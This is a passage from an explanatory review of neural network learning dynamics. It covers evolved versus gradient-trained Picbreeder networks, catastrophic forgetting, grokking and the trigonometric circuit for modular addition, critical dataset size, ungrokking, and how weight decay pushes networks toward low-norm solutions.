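The two networks differ in more than the learning rule, and Kumar and colleagues emphasize the order of learning most. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and the 36th iteration, well before anything like a skull, so later features could build on it. The trained network was fitted directly to the final picture and learned the two halves separately.

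They do not blame gradient descent as such. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards existing Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the original networks, so a fixed target can apparently produce bloat without gradients.

Picbreeder also selected for networks that still produce a sensible picture after random changes to their weights, because a network left descendants only if somebody liked the look of its mutated offspring. The weight sweeps measure almost exactly this property. The difference they show is real, but it is less surprising than it looks because only the Picbreeder network was selected for this property.

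*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret images replaced the human visitors. Changing the weights of one resulting network, which drew a skull, gave fairly smooth variations that still mostly looked like skulls, but the network's parts did not correspond to features such as the mouth opening. Only one skull was examined, and the smoothness could still be explained by the way NEAT adds nodes and connections as networks evolve.

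Wiring seems to affect what a network learns. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the special wiring of an evolved network, randomized its other weights and trained them by gradient descent. Some of the intermediate patterns came out symmetrical, though the result was fragile. In another experiment, they repeatedly removed one of any two neurons in the same layer that behaved almost alike, then retrained the network. This shrank a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns, which other pruning methods did not produce at the same size. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture. They score a network by the share of its weights that can be changed slightly while an AI model still recognizes the object. A weight that does almost nothing passes this test, so the score may measure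 robustness more than any division of labour.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept the wiring the same and changed the loss. (Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley also co-wrote the original paper, so this is not an independent replication.) Ordinary training on a Picbreeder butterfly again produced disordered neurons. The researchers then added a second network, trained to compress each neuron's activation pattern through a narrow bottleneck and reconstruct it, and penalized the drawing network for the reconstruction error. With this penalty, gradient descent produced neurons that followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely. The results varied with the random seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well. On a different task, division modulo 97, a transformer trained with the most effective version of the penalty generalized after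 a median of 8,000 steps, down from 98,000.

So the accident view is right that disorder is avoidable. But gradient descent avoided it once training penalized it, much as the image classifiers of Butkus and colleagues used fewer channels and layers when training penalized their use.

### Does the disorder cost anything?

A defender of resource rationality can reply that the trained skull network performed its task perfectly. The loss measured only squared pixel error, both networks draw the skull, and using fewer distinct patterns saves no computation in a dense network of fixed size. Disorder that does not increase the loss is consistent with the network being optimal under its training objective.

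This is correct, but accepting it means accepting most of what the accident view claims. If both networks are optimal, optimality can't explain why training produced one and not the other. The reason may simply be that unified solutions are probably rare among the parameter settings that draw the skull. The simplicity prior of Wurgaft and colleagues doesn't explain it either. That prior is a bias towards simple functions, which need not produce simple circuits, and the two skull networks compute practically the same function in different ways.

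Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, goes further and argues, without experiments, that training on prediction error systematically produces fractured representations. The argument relies on the fact that different internal codes can fit the same observations equally well. This shows that training allows fractured representations, but whether it usually produces them depends on which of those codes gradient descent tends to find.

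The disorder may still become expensive later. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied what happens when training continues on new data, which often destroys what a network could do before. Their simplest case is the function |*x*|, which equals *x* for positive inputs and −*x* for negative ones. Two ReLU neurons compute it exactly:

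|*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

If the network multiplies this sum by a single weight *k*, changing *k* changes the slope on both sides. A network that has fitted each side separately has no single weight that does this.

Lehman and Stanley retrained both kinds of network on non-negative inputs only, changing the target slope from 1 to 0.25 and back twenty times. They then measured the error on negative inputs. The hand-built network forgot much less, provided the slope changed in small stages. It lost this advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth, which is unrelated to the symmetry.

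The evolved pictures gave similar results. The researchers retrained the networks on one region, such as the skull's mouth, and checked the rest of the picture over 30 cycles. In four tasks, the evolved networks forgot less than even the best trained networks from a search over sizes and settings. In a fifth, which added an arbitrary X to one side of the skull, every network forgot a lot. The targets in the first four tasks came from the evolved networks' own weight sweeps, which favored those networks. The evolved networks still forgot less with two targets made in an image editor, but the difference in pixel error took between 26 and 67 cycles to appear.

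Ordinary networks provide better evidence that organization is the cause. Lehman and Stanley trained some on the butterfly with a penalty for responding differently to its left and right halves. The penalty reduced later forgetting by 47 percent, while one that imposed the wrong symmetry increased it.

A unified organization therefore saves retraining when the new task fits its structure, but the original training did not reward that saving. Unified organization is also a different ideal from economy. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed encoding of a single skull might have no separate control for the mouth, so a network could be as compact as possible and still fail their test.

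### From one skull to large models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same defect, and they point to signs of it in the models' behaviour. In three trials of each version of a sum, GPT-3 was always right when the objects were pencils, pens and erasers and always wrong when they were chickens, ducks and geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. They reason that a single mechanism for counting should work equally well whatever it counts. They also cite a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, in which other researchers found rules for particular arrangements of pieces where a general rule would have been enough.

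They expect the damage to be worst where training data are scarce, such as at the frontiers of research, because a principle stored in pieces may not carry over to a new case. They again suggest that the order of learning is the cause. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has general arithmetic to build on.

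The skull network is very different from a language model. It learned a single fixed picture, so a mechanism for symmetry could not be reused on other pictures. A language model is trained on an enormous number of sums, and one adding mechanism could lower the loss on all of them. Kumar and colleagues raise this issue themselves, asking whether a network trained on trillions of skulls would become more unified or only more fractured, but they leave the experiment to others.

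The behavioural signs are also weaker evidence than the skull because, as the skull itself shows, outputs do not reveal how a network is organized. GPT-3 might have had one adding mechanism that received bad input when the objects were animals. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, and Kumar and colleagues accept that its arithmetic may have become unified, or that better coverage may be hiding the same fractures. If errors count for the hypothesis and correct answers don't count against it, behaviour can't test it. Ablation could test it. If switching off the neurons that add pencils left the addition of ducks intact, the two sums would have separate mechanisms.

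### Small steps and selection over a lifetime

A more general argument is that we should expect fractured circuits because of how gradient descent updates weights. Evolution tries random mutations and keeps those that help over a whole lifetime, so a mutation that is slightly useful in many situations builds up a large advantage. Gradient descent adjusts every weight to reduce the error on particular examples, so it accumulates many shallow circuits for particular tasks and misses changes that would help little at first but a lot later.

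The first step of this argument is the weakest. The gradient of an average loss is the average of the examples' gradients, so gradient descent also adds up small benefits. If changing one weight would help every example in a batch of 100 a little, with a gradient of 0.1 on each, and changing another would help a single example a lot, with a gradient of 1 on that example and 0 on the rest, the average gradients are 0.1 and 0.01. The first weight therefore moves ten times as fast. Popular optimizers such as Adam weaken this effect because they divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which can make the two weights move at similar speeds. But the skull network was trained on all 65,536 pixels at every step and still fractured, so attention to single examples can't have been the reason.

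The claim that gradient descent favours immediate improvements is more defensible. A circuit whose parts are useful only in combination receives almost no gradient until the parts roughly work together, while a crude rule reduces the loss immediately. With a squared-error loss, the gradient on every weight is proportional to the remaining errors, so once crude rules have cut all errors to a tenth, the gradient towards a general circuit is a tenth of what it would have been. Early heuristics could persist for this reason, unless something like weight decay continues to act after the errors have become small. Evolution has a similar difficulty with adaptations that need several parts, though random mutation can sometimes get it past a step that brings no benefit.

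The comparison also overstates what evolution has achieved. Selection over lifetimes has mostly produced animals with specialized abilities, and human general intelligence is an exception. In humans, evolution produced a brain that learns. The skills a person learns are the closer counterpart of a network's circuits, and many of those skills are shortcuts too.

Finally, a shallow circuit can be general. The trigonometric circuit for modular addition works for every pair of numbers, though its network has only one layer.

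### The spandrels of San Marco

Another argument for the accident view is an objection to method that is familiar in biology. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin published *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, an attack on the habit of explaining every trait of an organism as an adaptation. A dome set on four round arches leaves four tapering triangular spaces between the arches, called spandrels. These spaces are a by-product of the arches, though in St Mark's in Venice mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the design was made for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of splitting organisms into traits, inventing a use for each, and replacing any explanation that failed with another adaptive one. The tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* may have shrunk as a by-product of the growth of the head and hind legs, even if they had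 some use.

People can easily fall into the same habit when explaining networks. If a network draws both halves of a skull with one mechanism, they could say this saves neurons, and if it uses two, they could say the second protects against damage. An explanation that fits either result doesn't show why the network learned one rather than the other.

Each of the three invented strategies compared earlier is optimal under some penalty for resource use. A has the highest net value if the penalty is less than about 0.0014 in accuracy per unit, B if it is more than 0.07, and C for anything in between. But no penalty makes a fourth strategy optimal if it has an accuracy of 0.89 and uses 4 units, because C is more accurate and uses only 3. Defending the fourth strategy would require adding a second resource that it happens to save. The objection that almost any structure is optimal under some choice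 of resources and penalties is therefore fully justified only against people who add resources whenever they need them.

This suggests how to make an efficiency explanation refutable. Its proponent should list the resources before examining the circuit and base the importance of each on the training set-up, such as the strength of weight decay. A known alternative then refutes the claim that the circuit is the best available if it fits the same architecture, performs at least as well and uses less of every listed resource. The evolved skull network could be such an alternative. To test this, researchers could train the other network with weight decay and compare the two weight norms. If the evolved network had the lower norm at equal accuracy, the trained one would not be optimal by that measure.

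Another test needs no known rival. Suppose strategy 1 is the best at price *λ*₁ and strategy 2 is the best at a higher price *λ*₂, with qualities *q*₁ and *q*₂ and costs *c*₁ and *c*₂. Then

*q*₁ − *λ*₁*c*₁ ≥ *q*₂ − *λ*₁*c*₂ and *q*₂ − *λ*₂*c*₂ ≥ *q*₁ − *λ*₂*c*₁.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the qualities and leaves (*λ*₂ − *λ*₁)(*c*₁ − *c*₂) ≥ 0, so *c*₂ cannot be larger than *c*₁. An optimal system therefore never uses more of a resource when the penalty on it rises and everything else stays the same. If networks reliably used more in that situation, no choice of *q* could make the claim of optimality true.

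The view that circuits are accidents of training should also be tested. Otherwise, its defenders could call every untidy circuit a by-product and every tidy one a lucky exception. A circuit would be strong evidence against this view if it kept its form across random seeds, data orders and learning rules, and changed only when some resource became more or less scarce.

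## Does training select the cheaper circuit? The evidence from grokking

A fair test of whether training favors the more efficient circuit needs two circuits that do the same job equally well with different amounts of some resource, a known penalty on that resource, and a way to change which circuit uses less of it. Small networks that learn modular arithmetic come close to meeting these conditions. They can fit their training examples by memorizing the answers or by computing them, weight decay penalizes weight norm, and memorizing takes more weight norm as examples are added. Researchers arrived at this test while trying to explain grokking, in which a network that has long since memorized its training data suddenly begins to get unseen examples right.

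### A late jump in accuracy

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill the gaps in tables of operations that combine two symbols into a third, such as addition or division modulo 97. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't indicate that 4 comes after 3. They trained each network on some cells of a table and tested it on the rest. In their best-known run, a network trained on half of the division table got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it was hardly better than chance until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get those cells right.

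The delay grew quickly as the data shrank. For a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 percent of the cells in the training set, removing another 1 percent of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. With weight decay, a network needed less than half as many examples as it did with most other changes to training. Grokking can still happen without weight decay, as it did in the run on division. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers formed a circular pattern.

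### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a circle is for in their network for addition modulo 113. Choose a whole number *k* and let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network first turns the input *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same with *b*. Its attention heads and neurons then produce the products of these numbers and combine them:

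cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The result is the point for *a* + *b*. Adding 113 to a number amounts to *k* full turns, which lead back to the same point, so the circle takes care of the modulus. The output weights then give every possible answer *c* the logit

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*),

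which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. This last step is only a weighted sum, because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers that the weights can hold.

A smaller modulus makes it possible to follow the method by hand. Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, with *k* = 1, so that each number corresponds to a turn of 72 degrees. The number 3 is at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and 4 is at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The first identity gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809, and the second gives (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, which is where 2 lies. The logits follow:

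| Possible answer *c* | 144° − 72°*c* | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144° | −0.809 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | −72° | 0.309 |
| 4 | −144° | −0.809 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so at *k* = 1 an answer that is off by one would get a logit of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network widens this gap by using several circles at once. The one that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For an answer that is off by one, the five cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If all five count equally, they add up to −1.97, compared with 5 for the right answer.

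Ablations support this description. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss, which was already tiny, by 70 percent. The five sines and five cosines occupy ten directions in the neurons' output. When the researchers removed those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

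### What happens during the delay

After identifying the circuit, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to track its growth through training, starting long before it affected test accuracy. The restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the logits, so it shows how well the generalizing circuit would do alone. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and is measured on the training examples, so it shows how well the network could still do by memorization.

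For the first 1,400 steps the network was memorizing, so the excluded loss fell along with the training loss while the restricted loss stayed high. From then until about step 9,400, accuracy on both training and test data barely changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, which means that the network was gradually coming to rely on the trigonometric circuit for the training examples. The sum of the squared weights also fell. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000 it fell sharply, the remains of the memorized answers disappeared, and test accuracy jumped. The jump came late because memorized answers produce confident errors on unseen inputs, and these errors had outweighed the correct output of a circuit that already worked.

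For most of this time the training loss was close to zero, so the network could gain little accuracy by changing its method, but its weight norm was falling. Nanda and colleagues concluded that weight decay probably drove the change. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a rule that discourages overfitting).

### Why a cheaper circuit should win

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this idea into a theory with predictions of its own. They write the quantity that training minimizes as

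loss = prediction error + (*α*/2)*P*²,

where *P* is the weight norm and *α* sets the strength of weight decay. When a network already gets every training example right, it can still reduce the prediction error by scaling up its logits, because larger logits make its probabilities more confident. Larger logits require larger weights, which increases the second term. Training comes to rest where the two effects balance. A circuit's efficiency is how large a logit it produces for a given weight norm, and a more efficient circuit gets more confidence for the same penalty. Gradient descent can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other, even when both give the right answers.

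According to Varma and colleagues, grokking occurs when a task allows both a generalizing circuit and a memorizing one, and the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. They tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables. Gradient descent learned only how strongly to use each table. The generalizing table was more efficient, with a norm of 1 compared with 2 for the memorizing table, but its starting values made it slower to learn. Test loss fell long after training loss. When they raised the generalizing table's norm to 4, test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally quick to learn, there was no delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not whether real networks meet them, because the researchers built the conditions in.

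The simulation can also tell us how completely the cheaper circuit should win. Let *g* and *m* be the strengths of the generalizing and memorizing circuits, which together have to produce a fixed logit. In the simulation a circuit of strength *g* has a norm of *g*^(1/*κ*) times its basic norm, where *κ* describes how steeply outputs grow with the weights. If the two circuits use separate weights, their squared norms add up to

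*g*^(2/*κ*) × 1² + *m*^(2/*κ*) × 2².

When *κ* is less than 2, each further unit of a circuit's strength adds more to the sum than the last, so the sum is lowest when the network uses some of both circuits. At the simulation's value of 1.2, this happens when *g* is eight times *m*. When *κ* is greater than 2, each further unit adds less than the last, and one circuit should take over entirely.

### The critical dataset size

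Varma and colleagues explain why the generalizing circuit should be more efficient by considering what happens as the number of training examples grows. Suppose a network has learned *D* examples and the researchers add one more. A circuit that computes sums correctly always gives the right answer for the new example, so the same weights produce the same logits as before. A memorizing circuit almost always gets the new example wrong and needs additional weight to correct the error.

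Suppose, using invented numbers, that memorizing takes 0.5 units per example and the generalizing circuit takes 800 units however many examples there are.

| Training examples | Cost of memorizing | Cost of generalizing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 800 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| 3,800 | 1,900 | 800 |

Memorizing the answers and computing them are equally efficient at 1,600 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. With fewer examples, a network that favors the more efficient method should memorize, even if it could compute every answer.

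Stronger weight decay should not move this point. If each unit carries a penalty of *α*, the total penalties become 0.5*αD* and 800*α*, which are still equal at 1,600. In Lieder and Griffiths's terms, the two circuits have the same utility on the training data, so they differ only in their penalties, and *α* scales that difference without changing its sign. Weight decay has to be present, and its strength may affect how quickly a network changes circuits, but not which circuit has the lower penalty. This makes the theory easier to refute than most explanations by efficiency, because nobody can choose a value of *α* afterwards to make it fit the results.

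### Measuring the two costs

To measure the weight norm that memorizing requires on its own, Varma and colleagues trained networks on sums with random answers, which follow no rule. For the generalizing circuit, they trained networks on large sets of correct sums and kept the networks in which the trigonometric pattern accounted for more than 95 percent of the size of the logits. They varied the random seed, the weight decay and the number of examples, then compared networks whose logits for the right answer were about the same size. The memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm when they had more examples to store, while the norm of the generalizing networks did not depend on the number of examples.

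This is the most direct evidence for the theory, because it measures the resources a circuit needs separately from the outcome they are meant to explain. Testing with random answers may slightly overstate the resources needed to memorize real sums. In real addition, 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 have the same answer, so a network can store both as one entry, but with 30 percent of all pairs in the training set, this would save at most about 15 percent of the entries.

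The results also varied a great deal between random seeds. Norms varied more among the memorizing networks than among the generalizing ones, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some networks that computed the answer. Varma and colleagues suggest that many circuits implement the same method with different efficiency, for example by using different key frequencies, and that the random starting weights determine which one training finds. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different mechanisms altogether. So even if training reliably favors computing over memorizing on large datasets, it does not reliably find the most efficient way to compute.

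### Taking examples away

The theory also predicts that a network that has already generalized can lose a rule that works perfectly. This should happen if the network continues training on a set smaller than the critical size, because memorizing then becomes more efficient. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums and then continued with a small subset. Accuracy on the subset stayed perfect, but accuracy on the other sums collapsed when the subset was small enough. The transition was sharp and occurred at nearly the same subset size for every strength of weight decay they tried, as predicted. They found similar collapses on many of nine further tasks, and the subset size at the transition was independent of weight decay for most, but not all, of these.

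Ordinary forgetting is a poor explanation for why the networks lost the generalizing circuit, because they received no new examples that conflicted with the old ones. Learning speed can't explain the loss either. It is always a possible explanation when a network starts from random weights, since the network may have ended up with whatever circuit it could learn first, but these networks had already learned the generalizing circuit.

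Ungrokking is also hard to explain by a general preference for simple functions. On such a view, a network that already computes sums by a short rule, and finds no example that contradicts it, should not switch to a list of answers unless the list is short enough to be simpler. The Python expression "(a+b)%113" has nine characters, or 72 bits, while each stored answer takes about 6.8 bits. By this measure, the list becomes longer than the rule at 11 examples, or at 106 if the rule takes ten times as many bits. Yet some of the networks that reverted to memorizing had several hundred examples to store. At 390 examples, the smallest subset in one set of runs, the answers alone take about 2,650 bits.

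What is simple in Python may be complicated for a transformer, which is why Wurgaft and colleagues needed their exponent *β*. Someone who favours simplicity could therefore define it as how little weight a circuit needs in this architecture, but that is the explanation Varma and colleagues already offer. The networks of Wurgaft and colleagues also moved from generalizing to memorizing for a different reason, which was that memorizing predicted the training data better. In the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues describe, both circuits can fit the training data perfectly, so which one wins depends on how much weight each needs.

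The same result shows how narrow this kind of efficiency is. A network that ungroks reduces its weight norm and may be close to optimal for its training loss, but it fails at addition because it can no longer add numbers it has not been shown.

### Networks that stop halfway

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might keep both. Varma and colleagues call the result semi-grokking, a late rise in test accuracy that stops well short of perfect. Their theory makes this possible but not certain, since training might also settle on one circuit at random. They looked for semi-grokking by training 200 networks from random weights, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six ended with middling test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of steps and then generalized completely.

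One hand-picked run used 1,532 training examples. Its test accuracy rose to about 0.55 after 8 million steps, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 1 just as the weight norm suddenly dropped. The researchers suspect that the network had found a more efficient generalizing circuit that took longer to learn. Later in the run the test loss rose again, and they do not know why.

Six runs in 200 is modest support, particularly as the researchers chose the sizes so that chance differences between seeds would sometimes bring the two circuits into balance. The mixtures also fit the simulation imperfectly. In a plain network, *κ* equals the number of layers whose weights multiply together, and with more than two such layers, one circuit should displace the other completely. Real circuits share weights and come in many versions, so the simulation is probably too simple on this point.

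### One threshold or several?

In the theory, the critical size is a single number, but estimates of it differ by a factor of four or more. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained networks of different widths on the same sums modulo 113. They again found semi-grokking, and wider networks needed fewer examples to reach near-perfect test accuracy. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, placed the threshold at about a quarter of all pairs.

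| Study | Starting point and training | Result | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues | Network that had already generalized | Test accuracy of about 0.7 | 800 to 1,000 |
| Varma and colleagues | Random weights, millions of steps | Test accuracy of about 0.7 in one run | About 2,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | Random weights, vectors of 64 numbers | Near-perfect test accuracy | About 3,000 |
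| Huang and colleagues | Random weights, vectors of 32 numbers | Near-perfect test accuracy | About 4,000 |
| Singh and colleagues | Random weights, at most 30,000 steps, modulo 107 | Grokking appears | Between 2,900 and 3,400 |

Some of the spread must come from differences in training length. Varma and colleagues saw a network generalize fully from 1,532 examples, but only after 18 million steps. A network that fails with 2,500 examples in 30,000 steps may therefore just need more training.

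The difference between the first two rows matters more. With the same task and architecture, a network that began with the generalizing circuit kept most of its accuracy on about half as many examples as one that began from random weights. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept" for this reason. They also found that networks that began with the generalizing circuit always reached a lower training loss, so a better solution existed that training from random weights did not reach. The circuit a network ends up with therefore depends partly on the weights it started from.

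The effect of width is harder to interpret. Wider networks needed fewer examples before they generalized. If spare capacity were all that mattered, they should have needed more, because Huang and colleagues confirmed that wider networks can memorize more random answers. Efficiency could still explain the result if extra width improves the efficiency of the trigonometric circuit by a larger factor than it improves that of memorization. Testing this would require repeating the measurements of Varma and colleagues at several widths.

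The training signal also affects how much data a network needs to generalize. Singh and colleagues got networks to generalize from only 20 percent of the pairs, even without weight decay, by also training them to match the probabilities produced by a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. This result is compatible with a critical dataset size. A network that has to reproduce a whole set of probabilities has more to memorize for each example, so the efficiency explanation would also predict a lower threshold. The grokked network's probabilities may also have guided the search for a general solution, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

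### Why memorizing comes first

Varma and colleagues leave open why generalizing circuits take longer to learn than memorizing ones. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that generalizing circuits do not always take longer. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo various primes and timed memorizing and generalizing separately. They measured how many passes through the data a network needed to fit the same amount of random answers, and how many it needed to reach 99 percent accuracy on unseen divisions.

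Memorizing time depended almost entirely on *f*, the information in the training answers divided by the network's storage capacity. It was about 12 × e^(11.1*f*) passes, so a network that has to fill a tenth of its capacity needs about 37 passes, and one that has to fill half of it needs about 3,000. Generalizing time fell less steeply as networks grew. Small networks therefore generalized faster than they memorized, and got unseen divisions right without any delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. Consistent grokking began at around the size where the two times were equal, though with a systematic offset. Song and Ye predicted from the fitted curves that no size of network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. For 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten seeds.

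On this evidence, the memorizing phase is a by-product of spare capacity. A large network memorizes first because it can do so quickly, and weight decay then removes the memorized solution, which it penalizes heavily. Song and Ye acknowledge that the timing of generalization is not entirely clear-cut, because a network may also memorize some answers while it learns the rule.

They also estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Even at that rate, the network of Nanda and colleagues would have room for about two copies of the complete table of sums.

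### From modular addition to language models

Varma and colleagues are cautious about applying their findings to larger models. They consider only one constraint, weight norm, although a network also has to fit its data, pass information through narrow layers and keep circuits from interfering with each other. Their tasks are unusual in having two clearly separate families of circuits, one learned quickly but with a high weight norm and one learned slowly but with a low weight norm, and nothing in between. Predicting text involves many circuits that each contribute a little, and efficiency is harder to define when no single circuit gets the training data right.

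Huang and colleagues trained networks on modular addition together with a second task that can only be memorized. Generalization on addition then appeared only in networks about 1,570 times as large as those sufficient for addition alone. When the researchers separated memorization from generalization in the parameters, generalization appeared sooner. How much a network gives up by forming a circuit may therefore depend heavily on what else it has to store, which for language models includes a great many facts. Lieder and Griffiths's account treats what is given up as an opportunity cost.

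Evidence from language models is mostly indirect. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with seven billion parameters that sends each input through only some of its parts. They report that groups of training texts reach a stable low loss at different times, and that accuracy on related test questions rises later. Over the same period, the model sent different texts along increasingly similar routes, which suggests more shared computation. But the rises in accuracy are sharp partly because Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the step at which the model began to answer them consistently, so each group had to show a rise at that step. The similarity of routes also doesn't measure the resources a circuit uses. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) found no model-wide grokking in a smaller model, Phi-1.5, after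 further training on profiles of invented authors, only subsets of examples that behaved somewhat like it.

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports that the critical dataset size rises with model size, whereas Huang and colleagues found that it falls in modular addition. The tasks are too different for one result to overturn the other, but it would be unwise to extrapolate from either.

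*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) reports the closest analogue of ungrokking in language models. Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it continues sentences like "Sue cried because" with "she". By step 925 it chose "she" over "he" in 94 percent of such cases, including names held back for testing. By step 3,500 it almost never did, although the training data had not changed and still contained the evidence for the rule. The model had switched to the pronoun that is more common overall. When trained on simple children's stories, where the rule applies far more often, the same architecture kept it in all nine runs. Among the public Pythia models, smaller ones lost the rule more completely, and those with 410 million parameters or more showed no such collapse.

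Much of this fits the idea that circuits compete for limited capacity. A rule that rarely applies reduces the loss only a little, so a small model may do better to use the capacity for something else. But unlike the circuits for modular addition, the two habits do not fit the training data equally well. Changing the rule's frequency therefore also changes its benefit, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of the capacity it requires. One result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that frequency alone determines how useful a rule is. In the children's stories, turning evidence for the rule into evidence against it destroyed the rule, as expected. But when Li and Sreedhar added supporting examples to the web text, at up to three times their density in the stories, no model recovered the rule in a way that passed their checks.

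## Is weight norm the cost that training saves?

In modular addition, weight decay favours the circuit that needs less weight norm, although norm has no obvious opportunity cost in Lieder and Griffiths's sense. A computer stores a weight of 0.1 in as many bits as a weight of 10 and multiplies by it just as fast. Networks that compute the same function can also have different norms. If a ReLU neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves every output unchanged but raises the sum of the squared weights from 2 to 100.01. Either the penalty on norm stands in for a real resource, such as the length of the program a network runs, or the preference for small norms is a by-product of the training rule.

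### Where training goes after memorizing

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, worked out what weight decay does once a network fits its training data. One example is a model that multiplies each of three inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Musat trained it on a single case, with inputs (1, 1, 1) and target 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this case perfectly, including (3, 0, 0), which only triples the first input, and (1, 1, 1), which adds any three numbers correctly. Their squared norms are 9 and 3, respectively. From four starting points, training first reached the plane of perfect solutions and then moved straight across it to (1, 1, 1).

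In this case, the loss depends only on the sum of the three weights, so its gradient changes all three by the same amount. It can bring the weights onto the plane but can't move them along it. Weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so at (3, 0, 0) it pulls in the direction (−3, 0, 0). The loss then restores the sum by raising all three weights equally. The net movement is in the direction (−2, 1, 1), which is the direction within the plane that shrinks the norm fastest. The weights move through (2, 0.5, 0.5), where the squared norm is 4.5, to (1, 1, 1).

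Musat proves that the same happens in larger networks if the decay is very weak. Near the set of zero-loss solutions, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to the set, so only weight decay moves the network along it. Weaker decay makes this movement slower, which would explain why generalization comes so late. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir reached much the same result at about the same time.

A simulation of addition modulo 37 shows that reducing weight norm can lead a network that already fits its training data to a solution that generalizes. Musat recomputed the second layer of a two-layer network at every step to keep the training loss at exactly zero, and changed the first layer only to reduce the norm. Test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000. By then the network had arranged the numbers on circles, as in the trigonometric method.

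The proof assumes a smooth network, infinitely small steps and a loss based on squared errors, but most grokking experiments use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer and never reaches zero. When the set of solutions is curved, following the steepest decrease in norm may also lead to a solution that doesn't have the smallest norm. The smallest norm yields the right rule only if it suits the task. If the intended rule had been "triple the first input", the training example with inputs (1, 1, 1) and output 3 would have fitted that rule too, but training would still have ended at the weights (1, 1, 1), which give the wrong answer for most other inputs.

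### Holding the norm at a chosen value

If a falling weight norm causes generalization, networks might generalize at a particular norm. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained transformers and plain feedforward networks on addition modulo 97, varying their depth, activation function and weight decay. Five of the networks had 512 neurons per layer, and when they generalized, their root-mean-square weight averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032.

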